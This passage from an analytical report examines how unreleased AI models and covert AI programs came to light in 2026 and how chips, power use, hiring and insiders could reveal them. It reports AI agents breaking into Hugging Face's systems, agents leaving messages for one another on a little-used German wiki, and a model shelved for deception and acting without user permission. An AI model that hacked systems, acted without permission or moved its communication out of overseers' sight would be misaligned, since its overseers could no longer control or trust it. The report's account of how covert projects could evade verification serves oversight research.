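Meta, by contrast, moved away from open weights. Its last open-weight Llama release was Llama 4, in April 2025, and on April 8, 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta developed the model over nine months under the codename Avocado. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

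Commercial reasons probably mattered at least as much. Llama 4 had gone badly. *Life After Llama* notes that critics had accused Meta of training it on benchmark answers. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer and reorganized its labs. The article links the new model to Meta's ambitions for its products.

Constellation Research's *Meta releases Muse Spark model, aims to get back into LLM race* (2026) described the year after Llama 4 as "radio silence". Meta did have an unreleased model during most of that year. But it put the model straight into its chatbot, where it planned to earn money mainly through advertising, so the silence was not followed by a lasting hidden program or a paid product. Muse Spark was also not far ahead of its rivals. In Meta's own tests, it scored 42.8% on a difficult set of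 health questions, against 40.1% for GPT-5.4, and led Claude Opus 4.6 by about one point on a web research test.

The move may not be permanent. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the Muse family will include new open-source models. Eight of the ten releases on Raschka's list came from Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, so Meta was not following an industry-wide retreat from open weights.

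A missing upload may also be late rather than withheld. On August 12, 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro was available only through an API, which lets programs use a model on someone else's servers. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, Willison (2026) thought an upload was likely because DeepSeek had shared the weights of its April and July models. He later updated the post to report that the weights were on Hugging Face.

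A company that stops uploading models but still sells access to them has made them harder to inspect without hiding that they exist. It would be a stronger sign of an unreleased model if the company also launched nothing in any other form, though Meta did this for a year and then released a chatbot. While weights stay closed, outsiders can't count a model's parameters or study its design, so they are less likely to notice that a small public model is too good for its size and may have learned from a larger one that the company has not released.

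## How unreleased models came to light in 2026

In seven cases from 2026, outsiders learned about AI models they could not use. In most of them, a company or one of its employees chose to disclose the model. An accident exposed the model that came closest to a hidden program. No register, leaderboard or unpublicized code repository is known to have revealed any of the seven, though there is little evidence about what those sources showed before the models came to light.

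### Models that companies announced

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 42 days after its staff first got the model. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues also count at least six weeks of internal use before the announcement. The public may have learned of the model before April 7 through a leak.

Some outsiders knew earlier, including the partners, government testers and possibly METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between February 16 and March 16. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview in the second week of that period. The report's summary does not name the models, so readers could not tell from it whether Mythos Preview was one of them.

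Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its risk report of August 14, at least 30 days after staff began using it. The model may have been reported earlier. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. If that was Model 2, Anthropic disclosed it about seven weeks after training ended, but the successor could also have been Model 1 or something else. The disclosure did not settle why Anthropic had not released Model 2. thezvi suggests that it may be specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up.

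On October 6, OpenAI revealed its mathematics model by posting 722 manuscripts the model had written on GitHub. It did not release the model itself, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and most of the published results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If the failed attempts took as long, the whole project needed about 12,000 hours of a service that OpenAI sells to the public, which is too little extra use for an outsider to notice.

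The model that wrote the October manuscripts may also have been mentioned publicly a month earlier. In September OpenAI announced that an advanced model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but nothing published shows that the two models are the same. OpenAI has not said when its staff first had the October model, so we don't know how long it was kept secret.

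### A proof and a cancelled launch

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on August 10, 2026, reported that an employee had asked an "unreleased research version of Claude" to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros behave as the hypothesis predicts, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the model's techniques to lead to a full proof.

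About three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, he issued his own statement, accompanied by millions of lines of computer-checkable code. Mills reports that Alpöge, too, used an unreleased research version.

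The researcher seems to have chosen the timing himself. He called it "horrible" but said he could not bear to wait any longer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). A company planning a launch would be unlikely to describe its timing that way. It is unclear whether Anthropic had wanted him to wait.

If both results came from the same model, the public had known of it for 102 days before news of the proof appeared on November 20. If they came from different versions, the later one may have been secret until then. Either way, a reader of the August post knew that Anthropic had a strong unreleased model for mathematics but would have badly underestimated what the company could do with such models by the end of the year.

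The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI decided not to launch it. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal on September 28, reported that the company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without the user's permission. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

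OpenAI cooperated by giving an on-the-record interview, but perhaps only because the newspaper already had the story. Until that day GPT-6.1 Astra was an ordinary product in its last weeks before release. If nobody had reported the cancellation, an observer would have seen only a longer gap between OpenAI's releases. They might have suspected a secret breakthrough, when the real cause was a model that had failed its safety tests.

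### Two incidents

On July 11, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Five days later, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but the company did not know whose system it was.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) identified two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second was a research prototype for internal use only, which it had never intended to release and had since deactivated, although the earlier description had sounded like a coming product.

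Of the seven cases, this prototype best fits the description of a hidden program. OpenAI was not preparing a launch, so it had no reason to write a system card, let outsiders test the model or put the model's name in public code. Without the break-in, the public might never have heard of the prototype.

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 named the prototype as the main actor in the attack and mentioned another internal model, from the same family as Astra, that had misbehaved in a separate test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack also prompted Anthropic and Meta to disclose in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

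In the other incident, which began in May, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, to leave one another messages on pages that anyone could read. The wiki's moderator started deleting the pages in June, but the public did not learn what they were until September 4, when Seetharaman and Satter reported on them for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

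Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found the messages in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorized agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the activity came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither clue is strong, since anyone can choose a name and many companies rent the same cloud. OpenAI employees' visits to the wiki are better evidence, especially because the activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

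Reuters' sources said OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. The company confirmed it only after the Reuters story and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

Official questions had not revealed the matter. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. On September 7, three days after the news broke, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when.

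Neither Reuters nor Nolan identifies the models behind the agents, so those models may already have been available to the public. The case still shows that outsiders can find activity a company has kept quiet.

Other volunteers, in a group called Swarmchasers, quickly extended the search to more websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. They looked for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases and traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of these sites had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of them to any company.

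### The seven cases compared

In the table, the delay runs from the earliest known internal use or activity to the day the public learned who was responsible. "Unknown" in the fourth column means there is no good evidence either way.

| Case | First public trace | Route | Earlier change in registers, papers, leaderboards or repositories | Delay | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announcement, April 7, at the latest | Company announcement | Unknown | 42 days at most | Yes |
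| Model 2 | Risk report, August 14, or earlier reports of a Mythos successor | Company report | Unknown | At least 30 days | Yes |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Manuscripts, October 6, or the September announcement | Company publication | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Research version of Claude | Statement, by November 20, or the August post | Employee's statement | Mathematics paper in August, if it was the same version | Unknown | Yes, by the employee |
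| GPT-6.1 Astra | News report, September 28 | Press, with company interview | Unknown | Unknown | Partly |
| Prototype in the Hugging Face attack | Victim's notice, July 16 | Victim, then company | Unknown | At least 10 days | Partly |
| Agents on the German wiki | Public edits from May | Outside researchers and press | Unknown | 3 to 4 months | No |

Company publications revealed three of the seven unreleased models. An employee, a newspaper, a victim and a group of outside researchers revealed one each. If the August post described the model that later helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, that model also counts as revealed by a company, which brings the companies' total to four.

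Official registers revealed no unreleased models, which is unsurprising because almost nothing in them concerns models in internal use. The wiki report to the European Commission shows that a legal duty can keep officials informed without informing the public.

The count depends on which cases are chosen, so it does not show that leaderboards and code are useless. At least five other unreleased models surfaced in 2026 through anonymous tests or names in public code: Hunter Alpha, Ox Alpha, Kibitz, DeepSeek's MODEL1 and GPT-5.4. Adding them brings the total for leaderboards and code to five successes in twelve cases. But all five models seem to have become products within about three months, so these sources mainly gave early notice of launches.

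Only two of the twelve are known to be models that their developer never meant to release. Model 2 came to light through a voluntary report, and OpenAI's prototype through an accident. Two cases are too few to estimate how often either route reveals such a model. Even the seven in the table prove little about an indicator that missed them all, because an indicator that catches a third of such models would still miss all seven about 6% of the time.

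The discoveries were not independent either. The researchers who found the wiki were looking for rogue agents a month after the Hugging Face attack had shown that they exist, and the Swarmchasers worked from those researchers' data. In a quieter summer, only one case might have come to light instead of several.

### What insiders told Axios

On November 24, Mills made the broadest claim about unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described models far more powerful than anything either company had released. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. Recent advances had shocked researchers, and the models had proved difficult to contain in internal tests.

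Some sources thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Another group was debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house and let outsiders benefit through separate products for business, science and mathematics.

That last plan would make a hidden program much harder to detect. As with distillation, a company could keep launching products on schedule without releasing its best model.

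The article is strong evidence that the debate is real and that OpenAI and Anthropic both have better models than they sell. The Riemann proof and the 722 manuscripts are independent evidence of the better models, and neither company disputed having them in its response to Axios. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work.

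The evidence that the internal models are "far more powerful" is weaker. Mills gives no test scores and does not say how many models the sources had in mind. If two dozen people were all describing the same two or three models, their accounts are not independent observations. Employees who fear a model may also remember its most alarming results best. Mills does write that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, which sets an upper limit on the claim.

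### How far ahead are internal models?

The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. It does not explain how it got this figure, which may be a rough average of delays like the four months between the announcement and release of OpenAI's o3. But OpenAI had already disclosed o3 when that delay began.

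Other estimates rest on different evidence. The 42-day figure for Mythos Preview comes from two dates in Anthropic's documents. For Model 2, thezvi converted a small lead on a capability index into about a month of progress, but thought the result was too low. Informal guesses for the industry reach about six months, usually with no stated method.

METR had the best evidence because it could use the internal models directly, but the summary of its report gives no figure for the gap. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary of the full report, none of the models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones as of May 19. If that is accurate, public documentation caught up within about two months of the end of METR's access. This fits the institute's figure, but a machine-generated summary is weak evidence. "Publicly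 documented" would also include Mythos Preview, which most people could not use.

Some of these numbers measure how long the public waits for a particular model. Others measure a lead in capability, expressed as the time the industry normally needs to make that much progress.

The lead and the waiting time can differ greatly at any one moment. A company might finish a better model every four months and release each one two months later. For two months out of every four, its staff would have a model one generation ahead of the public's, a lead of four months' progress. For the other two months, they would have no lead. The lead would average two months, the same as the waiting time, but on any particular day it would be either four months or zero.

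METR's access began eight days before Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. A check of Anthropic's best internal model on February 20 could therefore have shown a much smaller lead than one on February 25.

The two-month estimate is also old. The America First Policy Institute thought the gap was probably widening, because companies had begun giving their strongest models to selected security experts before everyone else. The sources in the Axios article describe a large gap in November but put no number on it. METR may have newer direct evidence, since *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second METR exercise that ran from August to October.

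A model that its developer never releases has no waiting time. Its lead ends only when a public model matches it, and outsiders can't tell when that happens unless the developer publishes the internal model's scores.

### The models nobody found

These counts include only models that somebody discovered. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that information about how companies use AI systems internally was significantly lacking. Nobody outside the companies has a full list of unreleased models, so the seven discoveries could be most of them or a tiny fraction.

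A leak in July 2025 suggests that only a small fraction of unreleased models come to light. According to AI Frontiers, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Many were probably minor variants, as Meta's 27 private entries on Arena were, but the leak still exposed more internal models than all the 2026 cases combined.

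All seven cases also come from two companies, three from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Google and Meta are missing, although both gave METR access to internal models in early 2026. Meta was then about to launch Muse Spark after nine months of development. Their absence reflects how these cases became public more than how many unreleased models they had.

Suppose ten unreleased models belong to companies that publish risk reports and attract many reporters, and another ten belong to quieter companies. If outsiders discover 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will know of seven models, six of them from the more visible companies. Those companies would seem to have 86% of the unreleased models when they actually have half.

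Anthropic and OpenAI are visible because they publish a lot about their own failures, their employees talk to reporters, and volunteers are interested enough in their models to hunt for traces of them. A company for which less of this was true could have an equally strong model for longer before the public found out. METR's exercise had a similar weakness, because any participant could withdraw without the public being told.

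The known delays in the table are biased toward short ones. Suppose that at the start of each month of 2026, developers had finished one model that would stay secret for two months and another that would stay secret for two years. By early December, ten of the first kind would have come to light and none of the second. An observer would conclude that models stay secret for two months, although the average would be 13. The table therefore cannot rule out a model that a company has hidden since 2024.

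The discovered models are probably not typical in ability either. Outsiders heard about several because the models had proved theorems or broken into another company. People have no reason to talk about a mediocre internal model, and they may have none to talk about a strong one used only for routine research.

None of the seven cases involved a secret state program, and most of the ways these models came to light would not expose one. A state has no investors to impress or customers waiting for a launch, and it does not have to publish risk reports. An employee who announced a mathematical proof made with a classified model could go to prison.

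An accident could still expose a state's model, but tracing it would be difficult. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward ten days after the break-in. On the German wiki, the agents' account names pointed to OpenAI, and the company eventually confirmed the link. A state could stay silent, and its agents' messages might then look much like those the Swarmchasers found on other websites and could not trace to anyone.

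## Cross-checks: chips, electricity, hiring and insiders

An analyst who notices a suspicious gap in papers or releases should next look for evidence that is hard to hide. A state can order its researchers to stop publishing, but it cannot run 100,000 AI chips without a large supply of electricity. Chip and power records can therefore expose a secret data center. They are much less useful for finding a secret model inside a well-known data center, which usually requires an insider.

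### Cheap and costly evidence

A company can fake normal public activity for very little money, but to remove the physical traces it would have to get rid of the chips, and most of the program with them. It also has much less control over what suppliers, utilities and its own staff know.

Costly evidence is not always quicker or more accurate, though.

| Evidence | Likely delay | Common false alarm | How a developer could fake or hide it |
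|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Most of a year | Embargoes, staff changes | Release a stock of old papers |
| Public code | Days to weeks | Holidays, finished projects | Automate small changes |
| Job advertisements | Days to weeks | Ordinary growth | Move existing staff, recruit privately |
| Construction and power | None, or even early warning | New capacity for customers | Use many small sites or a known data center |
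| Chip sales records | Months to years | Chips in storage or resold to ordinary firms | Buy through front companies |
| Insiders | Months to years | Rumor, exaggeration | Keep the team small, punish leaks |

### What power and chip records can show

Analysts often measure computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws up to 700 watts. With the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, the total is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly the average use of 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show a data center that large, with its substation and cooling equipment, often before the first chip arrives. Grid data, such as requests for a new connection, can show how much power the owner expects to need.

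Neither source shows what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main ways to check compliance with an AI treaty: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. It lists satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

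Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that even with power readings from inside a data center, inspectors will struggle to classify a chip's work if the operator is trying to fool them. They prefer "compute accounting", in which the operator logs all the work its chips do, inspectors check the log, and the two sides determine whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation.

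The unexplained share of chip-hours has to be very small. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could verify 95% of them, the remaining 3.6 million would still supply about 5 × 10^24 operations, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A company could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in two months using only those unverified hours. An outside analyst has no log of chip use to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers among the methods that require access.

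Sales records are more useful for finding missing chips. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show where the chips went or how they were used.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, partly because only a few companies make advanced chips and partly because a large training run could be split among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, but each would draw only about 6.5 megawatts and could easily pass for an ordinary data center.

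This scattering has limits. The largest successful decentralized training run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with proper AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to recruit in secret.

### How many chips could disappear?

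The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much computing power a country could hide. In its scenario *Plan A* (2026), the United States and China agree to control AI development together. They first find existing chips and move them to data centers that both can inspect.

The group estimates that 98.5% of the chips could be traced, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text. Most chips are in huge data centers that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC should lead to most of the rest.

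A reader quotes a second estimate, about deliberate cheating, from one of the scenario's supplements. By this estimate, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The range is an 80% interval, so the group sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. American officials might have strong suspicions well before they had unambiguous evidence.

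These small percentages can still mean a lot of chips. The same reader gives the group's median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for later detection. At the rate used above, that many chips would perform 10^26 operations in about two days. If they were all H100s, they would draw about two gigawatts, so the country would have to hide its electricity use as well.

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects and say they still have "substantial uncertainty" about them. The bigger problem here is that the estimates assume two governments with inspectors, customer records and a treaty. An analyst with only public information today would trace far fewer chips.

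Recent chip smuggling shows that enforcement can fall well short of the plan. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025 despite US export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to remain untraced.

However, the two figures measure different things. Epoch counts chips that crossed a border illegally, and a joint search could still find many of them. If the world's stock of chips grew tenfold before a treaty, the 660,000 would fall from 3% of it to 0.3%. Smuggled chips need not go to a secret laboratory, either. One of the alleged cases is a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances.

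Epoch's estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have detected about a quarter of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based the central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch also notes that in one large case the US government put a hold on shipments long before the public indictment, so officials can know about missing chips well before the public does.

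### Research on eight chips

Large training runs leave physical traces, but much of the research behind them does not. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Barnett found that researchers had used fewer than eight H100 equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight of these chips draw about ten kilowatts, no more than a few household appliances, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

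A hidden team would still need more chips eventually. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important innovations bring their full benefit only at large scale. A team could find promising methods in secret, but it would need a much larger cluster to learn which of them work at the frontier.

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying a ban on some AI research, using a draft treaty from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) as an example. Eight concern covert projects, 12 concern organizations that have declared their work, and five concern the use of known chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

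Reading public research is part of the third method for finding covert projects, in which intelligence agencies search for violators they do not yet know about. It is not one of the 28. Scher thinks it might work against people who break the rules openly, for instance by publishing forbidden results for ideological reasons, and compares it to nuclear inspectors' reading of scientific papers. It should help most against rogue academics and small groups but do little against a secret state program, for which Scher ranks whistleblowers first and traditional intelligence gathering second.

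A legal ban on research into a subject would also stop both honest researchers and anyone continuing in secret from publishing on it. A lack of papers would then be little evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, while a new paper on the subject would be suspicious.

### Insiders and job advertisements

An insider can reveal a hidden model even if the company has no secret data center. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how past whistleblowers came forward, using cases drawn at random from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The 30 cases cover 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they exposed.

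Of the 30 people who spoke out, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range reflects missing information), and about half damaged their careers. Only four (13%) are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. But anonymous sources rarely become famous, so Beri and Baker think their sample contains too few of them. It also leaves out everyone who kept quiet and everyone whose warning had no effect. The study therefore can't show how likely an employee is to reveal a hidden program.

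It does suggest that insiders are a slow source for the public. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, but half of those first reports went to someone inside the organization. In the 19 cases where continuing wrongdoing had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. A hidden AI program may break no law, so its employees could have less legal protection if they talk. But at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, and employees who fear a model may have one too.

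Large programs are much more likely to leak than small ones. If each person had a 1% chance a year of telling an outsider, independently of the others, a program with 200 people would have an 87% chance of a leak within a year, compared with 11% for a team of 12.

Official channels also receive many unhelpful tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties, received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Many of the other tips may have been true, but the agency still had to sort through them.

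Job advertisements appear sooner than most leaks. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of them, which helps because companies edit and delete old ones. An observer could use such an archive to see when a company began seeking people with security clearances, for example, and whether it had done so before. The archive can't show what hiring was normal before it began, and a single advertisement may lead to 20 hires or none.

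Hiring data are a weak sign of a hidden program. A company can staff one by moving people it already employs, and its best researchers are the obvious candidates. It can also easily recruit privately or post misleading advertisements. Archived job advertisements are more useful for checking other signs. For example, if a company has stopped publishing on a subject, they can show whether it still advertises for specialists in it.

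### How quickly must detection come?

The answer depends on how soon a secret advance could do harm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both promise to stop improving their AI, but either could secretly continue.

In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause. That is longer than its six-month lag, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that waited a year before cheating would therefore need only 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would need 5.7.

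Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both obey, 3.2 if it alone cheats and the rival doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating that is caught in time leads to a race, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. At Gan's assumed price, this buys enough monitoring to find a cheat once every 18 months on average. The chance of detection within *w* months is then

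1 − e^(−*w*/18)

which reaches 32% when *w* is 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. If the follower could catch up faster, no monitoring that both countries would pay for could deter it. Its catch-up time falls to 6.89 months about 18.9 months into the pause, and after that the agreement no longer holds.

This calculation assumes that monitoring can detect cheating from the first day. If signs can appear only after a delay, the catch-up time must be at least 6.89 months plus that delay. A two-month delay moves the agreement's last workable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. With a delay of more than about 5.1 months, the agreement fails from the start.

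Research papers would therefore be far too slow, since the observer in the earlier example needed ten months to notice that a company had stopped publishing. Many past whistleblowers would also have been too late. Construction and chip purchases could give earlier warning, but only if the cheat needed new hardware.

The critical window of 6.89 months depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so it should not serve as a general deadline. Halving the cost of monitoring cuts it to 3.45 months. Gan also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in the main example the original leader would still reach the most advanced level first. Even at the critical window, there is a 68% chance that monitoring would not detect cheating in time.

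In the model, every finding is true. This is its most important simplification for public signs, because a real gap in papers or releases often has an innocent cause. A country that restarted the race over a false alarm would see its payoff fall from 2.5 to 1.0. Slow signs are therefore a poor reason to end an agreement, though they can still help an analyst decide where to look.

A small hidden project would leave much more time for detection. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research computing power tenfold makes rapid, AI-driven progress about six times slower. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower is much faster because it uses its whole national program. Papers and leaks might reveal a slow project in time, but a small one would also leave fewer traces.

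### Combining a public and a physical sign

Suppose a company suddenly stops publishing on training methods. With the invented figures from earlier, this has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the estimated chance of a hidden program from 5% to 21%. The analyst then finds that the company's electricity use has doubled in a year without matching growth in its business. If 40% of companies with a hidden program show this and 10% of other companies do, the likelihood ratio is 4.

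If the two signs are independent, their ratios multiply to 20 and the estimate rises to 51%. But a big product launch could easily produce both signs, since a company preparing one might stop publishing to protect its methods and add chips for future customers. Suppose that, among companies that have stopped publishing, power use doubles at 60% of those with a hidden program and 50% of those without one. The second ratio is then only 1.2, and the estimate rises from 21% to 24%.

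The analyst can test for this by checking whether the company's power use also jumped before earlier launches, or by waiting to see whether a product appears. The analyst can also look for a physical sign that a launch would not explain, such as chips bought through a front company.

If the signs were independent and power use had not doubled, the estimate would have fallen from 21% to about 15%. It would not have fallen further, because the company could have been running a hidden program on chips it already had.
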